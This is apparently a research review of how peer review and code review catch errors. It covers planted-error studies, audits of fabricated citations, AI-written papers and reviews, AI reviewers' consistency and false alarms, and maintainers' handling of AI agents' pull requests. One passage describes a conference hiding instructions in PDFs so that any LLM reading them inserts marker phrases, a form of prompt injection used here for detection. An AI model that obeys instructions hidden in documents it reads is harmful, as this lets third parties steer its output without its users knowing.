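Counts may also be low because some reviewers stop looking once they have found enough errors to judge the paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described another experiment there in which none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the 300. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one.

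This objection is reasonable for reviewers who reject a paper, because three fatal flaws are enough for an editor. It is weaker for reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and they found fewer errors. In the experiment by Schroter and colleagues, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Baxt and colleagues likewise found that reviewers who recommended rejection had identified 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance had identified 17%.

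Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so studies of real papers are also useful. Hopewell and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, used a checklist of what trial reports should contain to compare 93 reports before and after review. Reviewers requested relatively few changes to the reporting, though most of their requests improved it. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies are gaps in the description of a trial, and the trial itself may still be sound.

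A small preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into peer review, was more favourable. It rated 21 rounds of review on 12 articles and judged the BMJ's process effective at detecting and managing study errors. However, the ratings don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

The experiments by Baxt and Schroter also took place long before LLMs, so they can't show whether machine-written prose makes errors harder to notice.

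### Fabricated citations in accepted papers

Fabricated citations provide more recent evidence on a much larger scale. Researchers don't have to plant them, and an auditor can still tell long after publication whether a cited work exists. But they mainly show whether anyone looked up the sources, and finding a fault in a trial's design takes different skills.

In January 2026, GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, reported finding 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* says the citations appeared in 51 papers, while other reports say 53. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) explains that both numbers come from GPTZero's web page, which mentions 51 papers in one place but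 lists 53 in its table. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

Three to five reviewers had assessed each of these papers, and the conference had told them to flag fabricated references. Some of the references should have been easy to notice. Ansari classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Two still contained placeholder text, including one whose first author was "Firstname Lastname". Others were harder to notice because they had a valid identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have seen a real article. This was the main fault in four references and a secondary fault in another 29.

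*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found a much higher rate at the same conference. The study's software, RefChecker, looked up the references in accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and a computer security conference, USENIX Security. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably fabricated. This is over four times GPTZero's rate, even though GPTZero also counted papers with just one. Both tools treat a real title with the wrong authors as suspicious, so the definitions may not explain the difference. GPTZero's staff confirmed every case, which removes false alarms but can't catch fabrications the software missed.

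Fabricated citations increased quickly at three leading conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions, including workshops, and found fabricated citations in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). The rate was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the six conferences. The organisers of ACL 2026 then checked the final versions of papers they had already accepted and found that over 100 cited work that did not exist. They withdrew those acceptances, and the authors had to resubmit.

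Some untraceable citations predate LLMs. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. An average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fabricated references in 2.3% of papers at SIGCSE TS 2026, a computing education conference.

The rate is lower in biomedicine but has risen steeply. In *Fabricated citations* (2026), Topaz, Roguin and Gupta examined 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical articles. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers affected rose tenfold, while the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose twelvefold (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers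 in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

In the largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the overall rate of fabricated references without classifying individual ones. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and preprints. Some real references never match a database entry, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so they took the share of unmatched titles before LLMs as a baseline and counted the excess above it as fabricated. In August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming that the trends up to August continued, they estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered these four collections in 2025.

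| Audit | What counts as fabricated | How it handles false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero's scan, described by Ansari | No source found, or only a partial match to a real one | Staff check every flagged citation |
| Russinovich and colleagues | The work does not exist, or the author list is substantially wrong | Software searches the web for unresolved cases |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work, or a similar one with at least two key details wrong | People check the flagged citations |
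| ACL 2026 organisers | The work does not exist | Senior organisers check every flagged citation |
| Xu and colleagues | No work with a closely matching title | People check all 2,530 flagged citations |
| Topaz and colleagues | The title appears in none of four databases | An LLM screens candidates; people check a sample of 500 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unmatched titles above the rate before LLMs | The earlier rate serves as an estimate of ordinary errors |

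### Fabrications and false alarms

False alarms are a serious problem in these audits because nearly all references are real. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabrications. If their software had wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand, it would have produced about 97,000 false alarms. They seem to have avoided this, since about 91% of the references they classified as fabricated in their validation sample really were. They did not measure how many fabrications they missed.

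İlter (2026) withdrew the main result of a citation audit because of false alarms. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on LLMs led to no identifiable source. A reader's question prompted İlter to check the papers again, using their source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. The original software had often added stray text to the identifiers, so valid references appeared to have no source.

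The first version had also missed the fabricated references. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications, and none of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Even with clean source files, İlter's automatic search included only five of the 13 among its 49 main suspects. The other eight resembled real works closely enough to count as partial matches. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for a well-known paper but an invented list of authors, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm the reference.

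Other audits show that removing false alarms takes a lot of work. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, of which 295 contained a fabricated citation. The share with a fabricated citation was only 5% among papers with one flag and 77% among those with four or more. Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues had flagged, and they confirmed 739. A conference that rejected every flagged paper without such a check would mostly reject papers whose references were real.

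The databases used to check references can also contain fabrications. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist, and at least two real papers cited it. An author could copy such an entry without using an LLM. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as genuine if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so they may undercount fabrications that have spread.

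These differences in method greatly affect the estimates. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 in the same archive in the last quarter of 2025, about a twenty-seventh as many. They checked only the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier, which invented references may be less likely to have. Zhao and colleagues' excess includes anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022, such as a shift towards sources that the databases don't cover. The true figure is probably between the two. Both studies found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, so the increase is more certain than the number of fabricated references.

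### How many fabrications review stops

Counting fabrications in accepted papers shows how many got through, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number that reviewers caught. Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring this rate for journals. They traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Reviewers, editors and authors together had removed about 15%.

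The 85.3% figure probably understates what journals catch, because it covers only preprints that were later published. If a reviewer noticed an invented reference and the journal rejected the paper for good, the case would not appear in the data. The figure is better read as the chance that a fabricated reference survives in a paper that a journal eventually publishes.

Zhao and colleagues were able to include rejected manuscripts in their study of arXiv. Its moderators screen submissions, with some help from software, but do not peer review them or systematically check references. In August 2025, the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. But because moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references were in manuscripts they accepted.

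Sakai and colleagues suggest that peer review filters out some papers with fabricated citations. They compared published papers with submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers. In the review round for EMNLP 2025, their software flagged 24.3% of the submissions that authors had made public, compared with 18.8% of the papers later published at the conference.

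The evidence for filtering is weak, however, because the flags are unverified, and nine out of ten flagged papers in their main study contained no fabrication. The gap was also larger a year earlier, when the software flagged 29.4% of public submissions and 15.0% of published papers. If fabrications explained that gap, about one submission in seven would have contained one, and reviewers would have stopped nearly all of them, since people found fabricated citations in only 11 of the 2,954 papers published at EMNLP 2024. More likely, drafts have untidier reference lists than finished papers. Fewer than a fifth of submissions were public in either round, and those may not have been typical.

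There is better evidence that reviewers catch at least some fabrications. According to the ACL 2026 organisers, reviewers identified many non-existent references, and the submissions containing them were rejected as a result. The organisers' own check then found the 100 or more papers that reviewers had let through. The organisers did not publish the number that reviewers caught, so the detection rate is unknown. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) report in *Is This the Real Life?* that the USENIX Security 2026 organisers rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions in the first round for non-existent references.

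Surveys and interviews suggest why so many fabricated references get through. In a survey of 97 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without looking at them. Reviewers interviewed by Fang and colleagues also presumed that citations were sound. Most affected papers contain only one or two fabrications among dozens of real references, so checking a few at random would usually miss them. If one reference out of 40 is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

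A journal may still catch a fabrication that a careful author missed. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine, described one such case in a Chinese newspaper interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references, but missed a false one that the chatbot had added. The journal's editor questioned it, and the incident led Topaz to begin the audit of PubMed Central.

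### Does a false reference make a paper unreliable?

A paper's experiments may be sound even if one of its references is invented. The NeurIPS board made this point in response to GPTZero's scan (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). For instance, an author might give an LLM a partial description of a real paper to format as a reference, and the LLM might fill in the wrong details. Sakai and colleagues likewise argue that the affected papers earned acceptance through their contributions, and that organisers should favour corrections over penalties.

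By contrast, Stringhini and Blackburn, who have both chaired conferences, regard a fabricated reference as misconduct and a sign of wider undisclosed AI use, and they ask why anyone should trust the rest of such a paper. arXiv moderators reject manuscripts for other faults, so the high rate of fabrications among rejected manuscripts gives this view some support. GPTZero's chief executive also told Goldman that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. However, software that detects AI text can wrongly flag human writing, so that estimate is less reliable than the evidence of fabricated citations.

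The number of false references in a paper also matters. One misremembered source among 40 is weak evidence against the findings. Topaz described a 2025 cancer paper in which 18 of the 30 references he and his colleagues checked were fabricated, so its account of earlier research can hardly be reliable. None of the audits has compared the results of papers that contain false references with those of similar papers that don't, for example by rerunning their experiments. Until someone does, a fabricated reference is good evidence that nobody checked that source, but much weaker evidence about the findings.

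Zhao and colleagues consider false references less common than citations of real works that do not support the claim, as happened with the 1980 letter on opioids.

Journals also tend to leave fabrications uncorrected once reviewers have missed them. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the audit had received no correction. Most of these papers were quite recent, so some corrections may still come.

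### Papers written entirely by AI

Reviewers have also assessed papers that an AI system produced from start to finish. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada and colleagues (2025) submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but did not know which. Two of the papers scored too low for acceptance. The third received 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was high enough, and the researchers withdrew it as arranged beforehand.

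This was a modest test, because the researchers had picked the three papers from a larger set the system had generated, and workshops accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference. Sakana AI, the company that led the work, judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. It also reported citation errors by the system, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source. AI systems have improved greatly since early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how a current system would do.

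A good score also doesn't prove that the reviewers were fooled. The successful paper reported that a proposed training method had not worked, and a workshop on negative results might reasonably accept it. To find out what the reviewers missed, someone would have to check the code and data independently and compare any faults they found with those the reviewers identified.

Papers whose authors don't disclose that an AI system wrote them are harder still to judge. Stringhini and Blackburn cite an estimate that 199 manuscripts at ICLR 2025 were fully AI-generated. The estimate doesn't measure whether those papers contain errors, so it can't show whether reviewers catch fewer errors in AI-written papers than in human-written ones.

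## Do AI reviewers catch what people miss?

LLMs now write many reviews as well as papers. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the detection company Pangram scanned about 75,800 reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026 and classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Whether this helps or harms peer review depends partly on what reviewers ask the LLM to do. In 2026 tests, the best AI systems found most of the errors that researchers had planted in papers. People found a much smaller share in the medical experiments, though the papers and errors were different. The scores that AI systems give papers are less useful, because they vary greatly between models and may not reflect the errors the same system found.

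### How much reviewing AI already does

Pangram's software classifies a text as human-written, AI-generated or a mixture, based only on the text itself. It doesn't show whether the reviewer read the paper or whether the criticisms are right. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. When a person had written a review and an LLM had polished it, the detectors often labelled it as LLM-written.

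If Pangram's false alarm rate were 1%, about 600 of the roughly 15,900 reviews it flagged would be mistakes. That would hardly change the estimate of 21%, but it could lead to hundreds of unfair accusations. In response to the complaints, ICLR (2025) said it would use detectors to select reviews for closer inspection and rely on senior committee members to identify the bad ones. Reviewers could use LLMs if they disclosed it, but those who posted false claims or invented references risked having their own papers rejected.

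Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the method. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, banned some of its reviewers from using LLMs and hid instructions in the PDFs they received that told an LLM to include two specific phrases. The phrases appeared in about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, the detector Pangram classed 52.2% as human-written. The hidden phrases almost never cause a false alarm, but they can't identify reviewers who used an LLM without uploading the PDF. The other 47.8% of Pangram's sample may include reviews that an LLM only edited, so the true rate of rule-breaking is probably between 1.5% and 48%.

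Indirect evidence suggests a further rise at ICLR 2027. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) used an LLM to trace each criticism in a sample of reviews to a part of the paper. In the 2027 reviews, 27.6% of criticisms concerned the appendix, compared with 11.3% in 2026 and between 6% and 10.5% in the five years before. When four recent GPT and Claude models reviewed ICLR 2027 papers, an average of 62% of their criticisms concerned the appendix.

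If 8.4% of people's own criticisms still concern the appendix, as they did from 2021 to 2024, and all other criticisms come from models like these four, then a rough estimate from these figures would be that 36% of the criticisms in the 2027 reviews come from AI. The true share could be quite different, because the papers the models reviewed had somewhat longer appendices and reviewers may choose which AI criticisms to copy.

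### What an AI score is worth

A useful score should at least stay much the same when a model reviews the same paper again. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in October 2026 with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, repeating each evaluation ten times under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. But most of the changes were small, and the scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, depending on the model. A one-point change matters mainly for papers near the borderline.

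Switching to a different model can change the score far more. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. The most generous gave an average of 8.43 and rated 99% of the papers at least a weak accept, while the strictest gave an average of 3.95 and rated 7% that highly. A conference that relied on one of these two models would accept nearly every paper or almost none, depending on which it chose. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

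Consistent scores can also be inaccurate, since a reviewer who gave every paper a 7 would be perfectly consistent. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open-weight models review 165 ICLR 2026 papers. When the models saw only the text, they came close to doing this, with average scores ranging from 7.0 to 7.2 across groups of papers that human reviewers had given averages of 3.4 to 6.8.

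Newer models can be better at ranking papers than at rating them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured how often a model placed a randomly chosen accepted ICLR 2026 paper above a rejected one. GPT-6 Astra's ratings did so 51% of the time, which is about chance, but its percentile rankings did so 72% of the time. On 99 papers from ICLR 2027, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer's ratings. The sample was too small to rule out that Claude and the third reviewer were equally good at predicting that average.

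Recent models may rank papers at least as well as one human reviewer, but this is a low standard because human reviewers agree so little. Across all 36,464 active ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, the correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was 0.20. These comparisons also measure agreement with human reviewers, who may all like a paper that has a hidden error.

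Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who tested eight models on 1,404 conference submissions. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

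Most reviewers who use an LLM presumably still choose the score themselves. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether the rules on LLMs affect scores. One policy banned LLMs, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban. These papers received an average score of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 3.32 for the rest, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. A second comparison randomised the reviewers, and scores for the same 940 papers differed by an average of 0.002 points.

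The experiment compared policies that many reviewers ignored, so it doesn't show that AI and human reviewers score papers alike. Of the reviewers allowed limited AI use, 36.5% admitted breaking the rules. In the second comparison, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy, so the policy seems to have changed only about one review in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores was about −0.07 to 0.07. If the policy affected scores only through those changed reviews, AI involvement could still have raised or lowered a review's score by about half a point.

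### Planted errors and false alarms

The AAAI-26 conference ran the largest official trial of AI reviewing, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). A system built on GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, and could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Every paper still had human reviewers, and the AI gave no score or recommendation.

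Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference to test how many the AI review system would find. It found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for the same kind of review. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, such as a misleading account of how the work relates to earlier research. They did not measure false alarms on unaltered papers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain them. A check of 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews found no invented sources and one wrong venue.

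In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) later measured both detections and false alarms. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints too recent to be in the models' training data and made three altered copies of each. Each copy usually had four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. The errors ranged from a small mismatch between two decimals to percentages that totalled more than 100. Reviewers also received a clean copy of each paper.

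| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Wrong flags, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Wrong flags, machine learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, opens cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and runs code to check numbers. The "wrong flags" columns show the share of criticisms of clean copies that were clearly false, which is not the same as a false alarm rate. In 15 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions made nine clearly false criticisms and Skepthical made four. Criticisms of mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

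An AI reviewer can do a surface review or something closer to a careful one, depending on its instructions. Claude Code can run programs and open files, but when Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked it for a referee report, it read the paper and replied without running any calculations. It found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, the same model wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61.0%. Even then, it never opened a cited paper, although it had access to them. It found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which has to open the sources, found 46.7%.

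Learning to write typical reviews seems to help little with finding errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the errors in either field. Its size probably contributed, but a model can learn from past reviews how criticism usually sounds without learning to check a calculation.

Two other planted-error tests produced similar detection rates, but neither reports a false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best system caught 71.6% of errors in papers from eight subject classes, and six models together caught 83.3%. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed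 the statement that the authors reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

GPT-5.5 made 512 criticisms, about 51 per paper, in catching those 71 errors. Some of the others may identify real faults in the original papers, but someone has to check which ones do. At five minutes per criticism, checking them all would take over four hours per paper.

These rates of 60% to 80% are about twice the rate at which medical reviewers found major errors, but the two are not directly comparable. In the tests by Zubeldia and Biswas, LLMs both planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, with little human checking. LLMs may spot such errors more easily than natural ones. People might also have done badly on these papers. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted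 flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, directly compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 that well-paid experts had written for a Harvard service. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5, given the manuscripts, preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most of their 30 blind comparisons.

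However, the service had asked its reviewers for constructive advice to authors, and nobody had planted errors in the papers. The result therefore shows that AI can give more useful and accurate feedback, but not how many serious errors either side missed. Studies at individual journals disagree. For 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

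People also notice things that AI misses. In the study by Wei and colleagues, all eight models together did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified, though some of those may be matters of taste or mistakes by the reviewers. Of the AAAI reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

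### When a reviewer finds an error but does not act on it

Finding an error protects a journal only if the finding affects the decision, and an AI reviewer can find an error but leave it out of its final review. In the AAAI test, the stage that examined significance found 53% of the planted significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* (2026) likewise reports that some errors recorded in its system's working notes never appeared in the final review.

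An error noted in the final review can still have no effect on the verdict. The 2025 paper *BadScientist* reported that AI reviewers recommended accepting fabricated papers while noting concerns about their integrity. In Alharbi's study, an AI editor read each manuscript and two AI reviews, then decided whether to accept the paper. Its decisions matched those of a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. The written criticisms apparently made no difference beyond the scores, which were high for almost every paper.

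People may ignore AI criticisms too. Only 13.8% of the AAAI reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. In some cases the AI review probably confirmed what they already thought. But participants also complained that the reviews were long and overemphasized minor issues, which makes a serious error easier to overlook. A list of 51 criticisms has limited use for an editor unless it shows which ones would invalidate the results.

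### Extra checking or faster surface review?

Supporters of AI review see it as a way to do more checking. A review by GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper, and such a system can repeat every calculation in a paper, which a tired volunteer would not do. Many reviewers are open to the idea. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some form of trial in which ICML would add clearly labelled AI reviews to human ones, and 29.9% opposed it.

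Critics fear that AI will mainly produce superficial reviews faster. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that AI reviewers agree with each other too much, and that the way a paper is written affects their scores. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing without pay and are already overburdened, so they are strongly tempted to automate it. If three reviewers consult similar models, an editor may mistake one opinion for three. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper overlap more than they used to, including at ICLR 2027.

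In Litvak's test, running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, while combining different models raised the number found from 71 to 91. Three reviewers who all relied on GPT-5.5 would therefore probably catch little more than one would alone. An organiser who wants extra checks would do better to combine the findings of several different models.

Both sides have evidence because they are mostly describing different uses of AI review. AI review adds checks when the system has to run the calculations and open the sources, and a person then verifies the serious criticisms. Authors could use it this way before submitting, and editors could use it alongside human reviewers. An AI score adds much less, and a reviewer who pastes in an AI review without reading the paper removes a human check. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can do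 a reviewer's job of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with trusted human reviewers.

Some of the least favourable results come from models well behind the current ones. Alharbi's two models found only 12.1% of the planted errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check claims. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5, which AAAI used, and GPT-5.5, which did well in the later tests, so current systems probably find more errors. They may also produce more minor criticisms. Ghosh and colleagues report that less than 30% of GPT-5's criticisms concerned the appendix, compared with about 60% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of the appendix criticisms may reveal real faults, since people rarely look there, but many concerned small statistical details or asked for more experiments.

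## What gets through code review and security reporting?

A software project can run a proposed change in minutes, whereas a referee can rarely rerun an experiment. This should make it hard for plausible errors to pass code review, but automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and reviewers have to find the rest by reading. Many projects also accept reports of alleged security flaws in code that people already use. There is usually no automatic way to test these reports, so a maintainer has to work out whether each claim is true.

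### What reviewers see and what they miss

A reviewer who opens a pull request sees the lines the developer added and removed, a description of the change and the results of any automatic tests. The reviewer may spot a mistake within those lines, but will find it harder to notice that a distant part of the program depends on the old behaviour, because they have to know about that part and look at it. The description can also mislead, since the reviewer learns what the change is supposed to do before reading the code.

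Flaws found years later give some idea of what reviewers miss. One well-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The maintainers check it with strict compiler settings, several code analysers and fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected input to make it fail. But in August 2025, researchers using AI tools began to report real flaws that these checks had missed.

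*A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) describes most of the bugs as small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables and misread return codes. One memory leak looked easy to spot in hindsight but had been in the code for over a decade. Another report described a security flaw in an old login feature. Attackers could not reach the flaw, but only because another bug had broken the feature. The maintainers then removed the feature.

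Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that by May 2026, AI scans had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. That is a modest number for curl, which normally fixes several hundred bugs per release. It doesn't show how often human reviewers catch errors, because nobody counted the errors they stopped before merging. The US defence research agency DARPA planted vulnerabilities in curl and other projects for a contest it ran in August 2025, but the contest tested AI tools, not people.

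Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg thinks people are bad at reviewing code because they get bored. In October 2025, Stenberg had tried an AI reviewer on pull requests and found it underwhelming. By May 2026, curl was using two such tools, and he credited them with keeping out some, but not all, new bugs.

### How often maintainers merge changes by AI agents

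AI agents can also write a change and open the pull request themselves. Much of the research on how maintainers treat these changes uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that the dataset's creators recognised the agents by their accounts, labels and other traces. Researchers mostly study a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these, so any average over the set mainly reflects Codex.

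Maintainers merge most pull requests written by AI agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. The rate varies widely by agent, averaging 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude Code and 45% for GitHub Copilot in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Maintainers merged documentation changes at a higher rate than most other kinds of work.

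Some of this variation may reflect how people use the agents. Copilot opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it a problem, so its failed attempts show up as rejected pull requests. A developer who checks the same agent's work first and submits only the good results would have a higher merge rate. The rate also depends on which pull requests a study includes. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) included only closed pull requests, under permissive licences, that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. In that sample, maintainers merged 68% of Copilot's changes.

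In the same projects, maintainers still accepted human-written pull requests more often than those made with AI agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two comparisons that found this. One used the first version of AIDev. The other, by Watanabe and colleagues, compared changes made with Claude Code to changes the same developers had written themselves for the same projects, so less trusted users can't explain the gap.

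A refusal doesn't always mean that a reviewer found an error. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of refused pull requests and attributed most refusals to reviewers abandoning the discussion, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Hindi and colleagues looked at refused pull requests with review comments and found that most had functional faults. Both results can be true because reviewers are more likely to comment when they have found something wrong. Most of the refused pull requests in the second study had no comments on specific lines, which limits any study of reviewers' reasons. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), for example, infers the reason for each refusal from the discussion, which is often sparse.

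AI agents' bug fixes are accepted less often than their pull requests overall. Of the 3,225 fixes submitted by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, maintainers closed 46% without merging them, according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026). The study leaves out Codex, the agent with the highest acceptance rate, which may explain part of the difference.

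It is harder to tell how closely anyone reads these changes. Of the 11,048 changes in the sample, 11% had no comment from a person, though a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Software also does a growing share of the reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated reviews now outnumber human ones in projects that have adopted agents.

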